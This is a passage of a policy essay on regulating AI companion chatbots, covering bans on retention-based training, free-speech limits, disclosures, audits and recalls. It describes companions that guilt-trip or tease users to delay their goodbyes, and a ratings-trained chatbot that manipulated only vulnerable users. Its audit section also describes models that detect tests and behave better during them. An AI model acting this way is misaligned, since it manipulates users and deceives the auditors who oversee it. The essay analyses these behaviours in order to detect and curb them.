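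They could also get round it. A companion that has learned not to answer "I should go to bed" by offering a secret might start a gripping story at ten to midnight, before the user mentions bed. Much of what attaches people to a companion is also harder to count than goodbyes. Inspectors have no measure of excessive empathy, for example, yet Roeingh points out that a chatbot can feel like a friend without ever calling itself one if its replies are consistently empathic and agreeable.

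A property rule looks like the best of these options for goodbyes, because the behaviour is easy to recognise and users have just said what they want. No such measure exists for dependence that builds up over months, so a legislature that doesn't want to wait for better evidence of harm would have to regulate how companies train and choose their models.

### Barring retention as a reward

Suppose a law banned companies from using retention as a reward when they train chatbots for minors' accounts. Read literally, it would cover none of the three developers. Developer A rewards its chatbot when the user sends another message, which is a measure of engagement, not retention. Developer B rewards ratings. Developer C measures retention but doesn't train on it.

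A better draft would bar companies from using any measure of how long or how often minors use the service, either as a reward or to choose between versions. That would cover A and C but not B.

A could then comply with the letter of the law by switching to a proxy, a permitted measure that tends to rise with the forbidden one. User agreement is an obvious candidate, since in Slingshot AI's simulations it raised predicted retention more than choosing replies by predicted return did. A might therefore retain more minors than a competitor that broke the law.

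Some simple arithmetic shows how little a narrow ban might cost a company like C. Suppose C has several versions, and that their retention and their scores on a permitted proxy both follow bell curves, with a correlation of ρ between them. If C keeps the version with the best proxy score, its expected gain in retention is

G(proxy) = ρ × G(retention),

where G(retention) is the gain from choosing on retention directly. With a correlation of 0.8, C keeps 80% of the gain. A stricter law might ban every measure with a correlation above 0.5, but C could combine measures below the limit. Two measures that each have a correlation of 0.5 with retention, and none with each other, produce a combined score with a correlation of √(0.5² + 0.5²), or about 0.71.

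Social media companies already combine measures in this way. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) describes how Meta predicts the probability that a user will like a post, comment on it or finish a video, and combines such predictions into a single ranking score. YouTube told the same court that its system is "optimized for long-term user satisfaction". An inspector would need to see how YouTube measures satisfaction to know whether that measure differs much from a measure of how often users return.

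The Youth AI Privacy Act is the American bill that comes closest to regulating the training objective, but it restricts data instead. It would bar chatbot companies from using minors' personal data to train algorithms, and a Senate committee approved an amended version in August, according to Legis1. This could stop A from training on teenagers' conversations and perhaps B from training on their ratings. But either company could train on adults' data and then give the finished chatbot to teenagers. C might argue that choosing between finished versions isn't training.

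A rule could deal with proxies by barring any measure that a company chooses because it predicts use. Companies sometimes write such reasons down, as Meta's researchers did when they chose to reward heart reactions. But the rule would have prohibited that reward even though it seems to have made the assistant less clinging. It would also bring back the problems of an intent test, since B would escape and other companies would learn to leave their reasons out of their papers.

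Another way is to check the result. A law could require the company to compare each new version with one trained without data on users' behaviour, and to explain any large rise in minors' night-time use or in how often minors have to repeat a goodbye. This would cover all three developers and any proxy they chose. A rise in use would also be easier to prove than an effect on health, because companies already measure use. It would be a reason to investigate but not a violation in itself, since the new version might simply be better.

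### The objection that every good product retains users

People return to good restaurants, novelists and therapists, and an AI companion can't comfort people who don't want to use it again. If retention is a sign of quality, a company that ignores it will make a worse product, and a law against pursuing it will punish companies for pleasing their customers.

The objection is right about retention as a measurement. A sudden fall in retention may be the first sign that a chatbot has become rude or useless, and a company should be free to notice. Retention is much less reliable as the sole objective. Suppose an existing companion keeps 150 of every 1,000 new users for thirty days, and two new versions each keep 200. C's test gives both new versions the same score, even if one keeps its extra 50 users because its stories are better and the other keeps its extra 50 because it sounds hurt when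 they stay away, and 40 of those 50 have tried to stop.

A company can tell such versions apart if it also measures, for example, whether people stayed longer than they meant to or tried to quit and failed. A rule could therefore let companies use retention for adults' accounts only alongside such a measure. The version that tells better stories could still win. The burden on C would be modest, because it already runs the experiment and would only have to ask its users a few more questions.

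The case for a complete ban on training for engagement is stronger for minors, who are less able to judge how a habit harms them, but a ban would have a drawback. A maths tutor that teenagers abandon after a week teaches them little, so a sensible ban would cover companions rather than every chatbot minors might use. That line is hard to draw when general chatbots are also companions. B's case suggests a further limit to the objection, because B only gave its users more of what they liked and its companion still became clingy.

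### Free speech and the design of a chatbot

In the United States, any of these rules could face a First Amendment challenge. A court would first ask whether the rule restricts expression. If it restricts speech because of its content, the court normally applies strict scrutiny. The government must then show that the rule is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest, and few laws survive this test. If the rule burdens speech regardless of its content, the court usually applies intermediate scrutiny, which is easier to satisfy.

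It is still open whether a companion's replies are protected speech, since Garcia's suit against Character.AI settled before the court decided the question. *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* (Lyons, 2026) argues that many chatbot outputs are protected, and the digital rights group EFF adds that users have a right to receive them. *AI Chatbot Regulation and the First Amendment* (Thayer, 2026) considers the companies' claim much weaker, because a chatbot is an interactive service, not a public square, and it responds to one person. Even if the replies are protected, companies wouldn't be immune from liability. *AI Speech Is Protected but Not Immune from Liability* (Lyons, 2026) gives the example of a chatbot that defames someone, and says that what matters is a rule's purpose and its effect on speech.

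The ruling most relevant to training objectives concerns social media feeds. California bars platforms from showing minors feeds based on their personal data without a parent's consent. Meta, TikTok and Google argued that their feeds were expression, partly because their employees had decided to maximize engagement. In August 2026 Judge Edward Davila of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California refused to block the law, holding that the companies had not shown that setting such an objective expresses anything. A platform that removes hate speech conveys a judgement that hate speech is bad, but it conveys no opinion of cats when its algorithm shows someone a series of cat videos. The feed is "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests".

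This reasoning fits A's reward model well, because the model predicts whether a user will write again, regardless of what the reply means. A rule against using that prediction as a training objective would still let A's companion discuss anything, and even say "Already?", as long as A had not selected the reply for its effect on use. The same reasoning applies to C, which chose between versions by comparing a metric.

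However, the ruling is preliminary, and Davila noted that further evidence could change the result. A commentary from the think tank AEI argues that Davila read the Supreme Court's 2024 decision on content moderation too narrowly, and that the ruling makes it harder for minors to receive lawful speech they want. The 2024 decision protected platforms' choices about which posts to carry, but left open whether feeds that respond only to users' behaviour are also protected. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) takes the opposite view to Davila's and treats a developer's choice of objectives for its model as protected.

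Some differences between companions and feeds could help the companies. Other people make the videos in a feed, but a companion's replies come from the company's own model. Davila could also separate the step of removing banned content from that of ranking the rest. A developer that trains one model on both written values and engagement may have no such separate steps, and could argue that a rule against training for engagement changes the character it meant to create.

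Other rulings on design, which the Congressional Research Service collects, have gone both ways:

| What the state required or prohibited | Court's view |
|---|---|
| Like counts hidden by default for minors (California) | Strict scrutiny; probably unconstitutional |
| Private accounts by default for minors (California) | Intermediate scrutiny; probably constitutional |
| Limits on under-16s' accounts on platforms with addictive features (Florida) | Intermediate scrutiny; probably constitutional |
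| Designs that cause a user to become addicted (Arkansas) | Probably unconstitutional overall, but probably valid for infinite scroll |
| Dark patterns that lead children to act against their own wellbeing (California) | Too vague |

The Florida law survived although it depends on a list of "addictive" features, perhaps because the list names features anyone can recognise, such as autoplay. California's rule on dark patterns failed because it required companies to judge what was "materially detrimental" to a child, and a test of "emotional dependency" could fail for the same reason. In a suit over social media addiction, another federal judge held that the First Amendment protects the timing of a platform's own notifications as well as their wording. On that view, it might protect both what a companion says and when it says it, as with an "I miss you" sent at midnight.

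Legislators therefore have to choose between a rule that is easier to check and one that is probably easier to defend in court. An inspector can check compliance with a rule about replies by reading them, but such a rule restricts particular messages and so risks strict scrutiny, as New York's ban on flattery and personal opinions from chatbots does. A rule about the training objective doesn't mention any message, but nobody can check compliance without the company's records. The goodbye rule might largely avoid both problems if it required only that a chatbot stop when the user asks to leave, whatever it was saying.

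### Free speech and compelled disclosure

A law that makes a company publish information regulates its speech. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three standards a court might apply. Strict scrutiny is the default. If the required statement is commercial speech, the court may apply intermediate scrutiny and ask whether the law requires more disclosure than necessary for its purpose. The most lenient standard, named after the 1985 case *Zauderer*, covers commercial statements that are purely factual and uncontroversial. A law requiring such statements only has to be reasonably related to the government's interest and not unduly burdensome.

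Laws that require warnings about harm have done badly in court. Courts blocked a Texas law that required pornography sites to warn of health effects, partly because experts disagreed about those effects. They also blocked a Colorado law that required platforms to tell minors how social media affects their brains. New York is now defending a similar law on addictive features. *New York hit with lawsuit over state's new social media warning label* (Mion, 2026) reports that the trade group NetChoice sued in November, and *NetChoice Sues New York* (Foster, 2026), written on the group's behalf, says the state is forcing websites to act as its mouthpieces. A required notice that a companion "may cause emotional dependency" would face the same objection, and the mixed results of the trials would help the company challenge it.

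Requirements to disclose facts about how a product was built have a better chance in court. California requires AI developers to publish summaries of their training data, and in March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal denied a request from Elon Musk's company xAI to block the law. Bernal treated the summaries as commercial speech because they help people compare models. Supporters liken them to ingredient labels and nutrition facts, according to the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project (2026). But Bernal applied intermediate scrutiny rather than the lenient standard, and warned that xAI might still win. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that xAI put its case to the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, on 18 November and that the court had not ruled ten days later. Lawyers told Transformer, in *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency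 laws*, that a broad ruling for xAI could endanger other AI transparency laws too.

The Ninth Circuit let California require companies to report emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy, but paused the duties to report indirect emissions and climate-related financial risks, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*. Sokhansanj and Arnold similarly advise legislators to ask companies for facts about a product, not judgements on contested issues. "We trained this chatbot to make users more likely to write again" is a fact about A's own operations, but A would have a good chance of persuading a court that the state can't make it say "This chatbot manipulates lonely people", which is a judgement.

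## What developers could disclose and what an audit could examine

The notice "this is an AI" is equally true of a companion trained to keep people talking and one trained only to be helpful. All three hypothetical developers, who trained identical companions in different ways, could display it. Telling them apart requires knowing what each company rewarded in training, how it chose the version it released, and how that version treats people who want to leave. The companion laws passed so far require companies to publish very little of this.

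### A draft disclosure

| Item | What the company would state | Main readers |
|---|---|---|
| Reward signals | Each user behaviour or judgement that it used to train the model or choose among replies | Regulators and researchers, with a one-sentence version for users |
| Release metrics | The measures it compared in A/B tests, the ones that decided the result, and the results of rejected versions | Regulators |
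| Farewell behaviour | The share of test goodbyes that drew each kind of manipulative reply | Users, parents and researchers |
| Changes | The date and purpose of each change to the model, the reward or the system prompt | Regulators and auditors |

The list of reward signals has to be specific. "User satisfaction" could mean a star rating or a prediction that the user will return tomorrow, so the company should state what it measured and over what period. The list should also cover the signals used to select replies, since Chai's 2023 system prolonged conversations entirely through that step. Regulators would need to know how much each signal counts. Otherwise, a company that gives return visits 5% of the weight and one that gives them 90% could publish the same list.

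The metrics a company uses to decide which version to release matter most when they conflict. If a company rejects a less clingy version of its AI companion because it retains slightly fewer users, an auditor can discover that choice only from a record of both versions.

Users need much less information. Developers could tell them on the sign-up screen: "We trained this companion partly on whether users kept writing. In tests, it tried to delay 4 of every 100 people who said goodbye." Anyone with an account could check the second sentence by sending goodbyes, as players can check loot box odds by pooling their results. Many users would probably ignore the disclosure, but parents, journalists and app stores could use it to compare products. Both sentences are facts about the company's own product, which makes them easier to defend in an American court than a warning about dependence.

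### What developers already disclose

When large AI developers release a new model, they usually publish a system card, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests. Some now cover social behaviour. In October 2025, for example, OpenAI added scores for emotional reliance to its published results for GPT-5. But system cards mostly describe how a finished model behaves in tests and generally contain little about reward signals or the A/B tests behind a release. OpenAI did not explain how it had used thumbs-up ratings in a GPT-4o update until after it had to withdraw the update.

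Laws on frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose ones, have other purposes. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. This category would not include a small harm to many people, such as a companion making a million users slightly lonelier.

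The EU's AI Act comes closer, with an annex that requires makers of general-purpose models to document "what the model is designed to optimise for". That is almost exactly the right information to require. However, authorities receive the document only if they ask for it, and a companion company that lightly adapts another company's model usually won't count as a maker.

The Act's stricter duties apply to models that pose a "systemic risk". Goutbeek (2026), in *Who profits when AI earns your trust?*, a European Policy Centre paper, explains that the Act's code of practice counts "harmful manipulation" among these risks, even when it happens gradually over a conversation. But the duties apply only to models above a threshold of computing power, and people became intensely attached to much smaller ones. The model behind Chai's 2023 experiments took well under a hundredth of that computing power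 to train. Goutbeek adds that companions fall outside the Act's high-risk categories, so their developers have only light transparency duties.

### Auditing the records

Disclosures are of limited use unless someone can check them. An audit could do this by examining the company's records, the companion's behaviour and its effects on users.

An auditor reviewing the company's records would start with the reward definitions, the data behind each reward model and the system prompts. The auditor could also test a reward model directly by taking a few hundred real goodbyes from users, pairing each with a plain farewell and a plea to stay, and having the model score both replies. If the plea usually scores higher, the company is rewarding attempts to keep users from leaving, even if its documents describe a different goal. The auditor could also calculate how closely the scores track whether users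 wrote again, which would expose a permitted reward that serves as a proxy for a forbidden one.

The company's A/B tests can reveal an objective that nobody wrote down. Suppose a company ran 40 tests last year, and in 12 of them one version had better retention while the other had fewer failed attempts to quit. If the company had no consistent preference, it would have chosen the version with better retention about six times. If it did so 11 times, retention was very probably its real objective, since choosing at random would favor retention 11 or more times only 0.3% of the time. The auditor needs the complete list of tests, because a company could easily pick a few that make it look balanced.

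Companies that expect an audit may write less down, so a law would have to require them to keep certain records. These would include test results showing how each version they seriously considered responds when a user says goodbye.

### Auditing the behaviour

An auditor can study a companion's behaviour without the company's help. De Freitas and colleagues sent each app 200 scripted goodbyes after a short chat, and an auditor could use the same method with more goodbyes. The auditor should test the app itself wherever possible, because a programming interface may leave out the system prompt or the step that selects replies.

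An audit should also vary the conversation before the goodbye. In *Beyond Small Talk*, Kwok, Ning and colleagues (2026) gave models equally personal messages after different conversations. The replies could differ depending on how much the simulated user had confided earlier, particularly in whether the model accepted or challenged the user's view of things. Most of these differences were still detectable several turns after the user had returned to small talk. The study didn't test goodbyes, but an auditor who says goodbye only after four friendly exchanges could plausibly miss how the model responds to a goodbye after the user has confided in it for an hour.

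Testing how a companion responds to goodbyes would also catch only some kinds of clinging. Chen and Hiniker interviewed a woman whose parents didn't want her to go to a concert. Her companion told her that her parents might not understand how precious the experience was to her. A companion could say things like this, or constantly ask for reassurance, and still say good night politely.

Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test messages with rules for scoring the replies, cover more of this behaviour. The best known is probably *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), which uses 660 prompts meant to provoke six kinds of manipulative behaviour. One category, "user retention", covers attempts to foster a sense of friendship, especially by misrepresenting what the chatbot is. AI judges found it in 77% of replies from 14 models, from 41% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 97% for Llama 3 70B.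 These models are from 2024 or earlier, so the figures are out of date. The category's name is also misleading, because the test doesn't measure whether people keep using the chatbot.

*INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025) tests how chatbots respond when users treat them as companions. Its prompts are based on Reddit posts and cover 31 such situations. When a user wrote "you're the only one who truly understands me", OpenAI's o3-mini replied that it was always ready to listen, while Claude encouraged the user to nurture human relationships as well. All four models tested reinforced companionship more often than they set boundaries. An auditor can't simply count replies that reinforce companionship as failures, though, because people use companion apps to get companionship.

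Isolated prompts can't show how a relationship develops, so researchers also use simulated users. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) includes an insecurely attached user who gradually tries to make the chatbot a stable attachment figure, to test whether the chatbot goes along with it. An auditor could run this simulated user through thirty daily sessions with the companion's memory switched on, and have the user say goodbye at the end of each.

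An audit should also check whether a companion supports its users well, because a cold, useless chatbot would pass every test for clinging. In *CompanionBench*, Liu, Chai and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated user on real conversations. It confides more when the companion shows real understanding and withdraws when the companion lectures or rushes it. Among 28 systems, those built for role-play ranked near the bottom, and the most common failure was offering warmth in place of real support. Users might therefore lose less from a rule against clinging than companies fear, though a simulated user can't show how much real people enjoy the warmth.

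An auditor should name a few main measures in advance rather than use every available test. The *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) combines 809 measures from 26 benchmarks. If an auditor compared two identical versions on all of them, about 40 measures would appear to differ by chance at the usual 5% error rate. A company or a critic could then publish only the differences that supported their case.

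### A worked example with 2,000 goodbyes

Suppose an auditor compares a companion's current version with a proposed update. For each version, the auditor picks 50 popular characters at random and says goodbye to each one 20 times, each time in a new conversation. Two people then check every reply for guilt-inducing language. A version passes if the whole 95% confidence interval for its rate of guilt-inducing replies is below 5%. All the figures are invented.

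| | Current version | Proposed update |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted goodbyes | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Guilt-inducing replies | 24 | 42 |
| Rate | 2.4% | 4.2% |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5% to 3.3% | 3.0% to 5.4% |
| Result | Pass | Fail |

For a rate p in n goodbyes, the interval is roughly

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

The update fails even though its measured rate of 4.2% is below 5%, because its true rate could well be above 5%. To pass under this rule, a version can have at most 38 guilt-inducing replies in 1,000 goodbyes. The company could ask for a larger test, and if the rate stayed at 4.2%, the update would pass after about 2,400 goodbyes.

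The two rates differ by 1.8 percentage points. The interval for the difference is

1.8 ± 1.96 × √(2.4 × 97.6/1,000 + 4.2 × 95.8/1,000),

or 0.2 to 3.4 points, so the update looks worse than the current version. However, this formula treats all the goodbyes as independent, and replies from one character tend to resemble each other. With 20 goodbyes per character and a modest correlation of 0.05 between replies from the same character, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.05, or 1.95. The interval then runs from −0.4 to 4.0 points, and the update may be no worse at all. Using more characters, and the same ones for both versions, would give a clearer answer.

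Small scoring errors also matter when the rates are this low. An AI judge that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless replies would add about ten to each count, enough to fail a version that really had 32 guilt-inducing replies. This is a good reason to have people check the replies it flags.

The auditor should run the test and record every attempt. A version with a true rate of exactly 5% would pass a single test about 4% of the time. If the company could test it ten times in private and submit the best result, the version would pass about a third of the time.

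The 5% limit is a judgement, since nobody has shown that any particular rate is safe. At 4.2%, someone who says goodbye every night would get about 15 guilt-inducing replies a year. The limit should also cover other ways of delaying people. If it applied only to guilt, a company could switch to hinting at secrets, which delayed people longest in the farewell experiments.

### Auditing the outcomes

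The best way to learn what a training objective does to users is to keep a holdout group. The company leaves a random group of users, perhaps 5%, on a version trained without data on how much people use the app. After six months, the auditor compares this group with all other users on loneliness, time spent with friends and failed attempts to quit.

*Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of young adults, suggests that how often people turn to a chatbot, and how that changes over time, may indicate dependence better than how long each session lasts. It also found that the results of existing questionnaires on AI dependence did not match participants' own reports of being dependent, so an auditor shouldn't rely on a single questionnaire.

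A single wellbeing score could also hide a harm. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) describes a survey in which frequent users were more attached to their chatbots, and attachment was associated with both greater wellbeing and a less clear sense of who they were. The survey can't establish causation, but its results are a reason to measure more than happiness.

Heavy users need a separate sample, because the heaviest 1% of a random sample of 2,000 users is only 20 people. The auditor should identify them by how much they used the companion before the experiment. Otherwise, a version that turned ordinary users into heavy ones would change who was in the group.

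The auditor also has to follow people who stop using the app. In *Living with AI Companions*, a year-long survey of Character.AI users, 108 of the 439 people who answered the second questionnaire no longer used chatbots. Excluding them would miss both those who had happily moved on and those who had quit because the app was harming them.

An experiment of this kind is too slow for deciding whether to release next month's update. It would mainly be useful for testing whether the behavioural limits are the right ones. If guilt-inducing replies turned out not to affect wellbeing but constant requests for reassurance affected it a lot, the auditor should change what it counts.

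### How an audit could fail

Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise emissions tests and pollute less during them. A companion company could similarly make its chatbot behave better with accounts that look like an auditor's. A model could also do this without being instructed to, because recent models can often detect when they are being tested. In simulations by Williams and colleagues, a chatbot trained on ratings learned to manipulate only the users who showed certain weaknesses. An auditor whose simulated users lacked those weaknesses would have missed the manipulation.

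More realistic tests would help. In *EUDAIMONIA*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had AI models rewrite real chatbot messages and asked seven people to pick the real message from each pair. For the most natural rewrites, the participants were right only 29% of the time, worse than guessing. But a model may be better than a person at telling the two apart.

A stronger check would compare the scripted test with real conversations. The company could run the auditor's scoring program on real goodbyes, on its own servers, and hand over only the counts. This would avoid most of the privacy problem, since nobody outside the company would read users' chats. If the companion tried to make users feel guilty in 2.4% of scripted goodbyes and 9% of real ones, the scripted test would have understated how often this happens. The auditor could plant some of its own conversations among the real ones to check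 that the company counted everything. The comparison would still miss harms that the program can't recognise, including some that develop over months of ordinary-looking messages.

An audit can also go out of date within days, because a company can change a system prompt in minutes. An update can improve one behaviour and worsen another. Huang and colleagues compared models released in September 2026 with their predecessors on nine kinds of behaviour. Claude Opus 5.5 used artificially human speech less than Opus 4.7 did, but its rate of failing to disclose that it was an AI was 16.3 percentage points higher. Companies should therefore rerun the automatic tests after every change to the model or its prompt, and report any results that exceed the limits.

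Developers can reasonably object to publishing the exact formula for a reward because it is a trade secret, but that is a weak reason not to show it to an auditor who is bound to secrecy. The broad categories are hardly secret, since researchers at Chai and Meta have published theirs.

Some audits cost much more than others. If two people each spent 30 seconds on every one of the 2,000 final replies in the worked example's farewell test, they would need about 33 hours in total. Most small companies could afford that, but not a six-month experiment on user outcomes with thousands of people in each group. A legislature could therefore require farewell tests from every company and outcome studies only from companies with many users.

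Once a test matters, companies will train for it. Kran and colleagues recommend fine-tuning models on DarkBench. That may well reduce the behaviour, but a good score afterwards could mean only that the model has learned those 660 prompts. Huang and colleagues published 969 opening messages in May 2026 and kept 229 longer conversations secret. Grok 4.7 and GPT-6 Astra, both released in September, had the lowest violation rates on both the public messages and the secret conversations, so their improvement seems real. Auditors should keep some of their scripts secret and replace them regularly.

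Keeping test scripts secret doesn't stop a company from moving the pressure somewhere else. A companion could say good night without any pressure, then send "I can't sleep without you" an hour later. Rauh and colleagues checked for notifications 4 and 25 hours after they stopped using each app, and any farewell test could easily include the same check.

### Approval before sale and recalls

Bernstein (2026) makes a more ambitious proposal in *From Bans to Recalls*, which Brookings published in May 2026. She argues that regulators should treat companions much like drugs and medical devices. Before selling a companion, a company would have to show that the product has guardrails, doesn't foster excessive use and doesn't displace human relationships. An agency could recall companions already on sale. American regulators treat software as a medical device only if its maker intends it for a medical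 purpose. Bernstein wants them to consider the software's effect on health instead.

Approval would require the company, which has the data and the money, to produce the evidence. But the proposed standard is very hard to meet. Researchers don't yet know whether companions displace relationships for most users, and a company would need a long experiment to show that its own product does not. A drug keeps the same active ingredient after approval, whereas a company may release a new version of its chatbot every month or two. Either every update would need its own experiment, or the approval would soon apply to a version no longer in use. Bernstein recognises that these products change and wants them monitored for as long as they are in use, but monitoring doesn't settle which changes need new approval.

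Requiring approval before release would also be hard to defend in an American court. Bernstein writes that courts have so far declined to treat companions' output as protected speech, but Garcia's suit against Character.AI left the question open. If a later court protects the output, it will probably be very sceptical of a law that requires government permission before anyone can receive it. Requiring developers to file test results before release would burden speech less and would still warn regulators.

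Recalls are more practical. Bernstein compares them to "over-the-air" recalls of cars, in which the manufacturer fixes a defect by remote update. OpenAI showed that this can work for a chatbot when it replaced the sycophantic GPT-4o in about a day. Most recalls in other industries are voluntary, but Bernstein argues that companies act largely because an agency could force them to. An agency overseeing chatbots would also need regular reports of harm and of changes in use, such as hours per user.

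Bernstein also describes proposed bans on companions for minors as recalls, because companies could return to the market with a safer design. The description fits bans that list unsafe features, since a company can remove them. It fits much less well when a law bans every chatbot that simulates companionship, because no companion could then return, however safe. A recall needs a standard that a product can fail and later pass, such as a limit on guilt-inducing replies.

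Withdrawing a companion can hurt people. Goutbeek recounts that some users mourned when Replika removed erotic role-play, and that protests from attached users led OpenAI to bring GPT-4o back within days of replacing it. A recall should therefore normally correct the harmful behaviour and leave the character and its memories unchanged. For companions too dangerous to keep running, Goutbeek suggests requiring companies to plan for the end of the service and let users take their data elsewhere.

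### Who could carry out the audits

No single auditor is well placed to examine all three layers. Anyone with an account can test behaviour, but only an agency that can demand documents, such as the FTC or the European Commission, can be sure of seeing the records. Private auditing firms could do some of the work, but an auditor that the company chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient. A regulator could instead assign the auditor and charge the company a fee.

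For the behaviour tests, Goutbeek proposes an independent body modelled on Euro NCAP, which has crash-tested cars and published star ratings since 1997. Euro NCAP can't ban a car, but when the Rover 100 got one star, demand collapsed and the manufacturer stopped making it. In real crashes, five-star cars had a 23% lower proportion of serious injuries than two-star cars, so the ratings reflected real differences in safety. Companion ratings would also have to match the findings of the outcome studies.

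The comparison with car safety ratings is imperfect because almost every driver wants to survive a crash, while some users may prefer a companion that begs them to stay. Ratings would probably influence parents and app stores more than those users. Bernstein suggests requiring Apple and Google to remove companions that break the rules, which would also affect companies based abroad.

Independent testers also need legal protection. A company can close their accounts or forbid testing in its terms of service, so Goutbeek wants EU law to prohibit companies from obstructing safety tests. Researchers in Europe who want to measure a chatbot's clinical effects on psychiatric patients would have to treat it as a medical device and go through registration and approval, although the same patients can use it freely at home.

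Someone also has to decide what counts as a failure in these tests. Huang and colleagues wrote their standard with input from psychologists, trust-and-safety staff, and lawyers involved in suits over harm from chatbots. They acknowledge that the standard includes value judgements that not everyone shares, and they let informed adults override its defaults, for example by asking for role-play. An official standard would need a similar exception, or it would fail a companion for playing a jealous lover at an adult's request.
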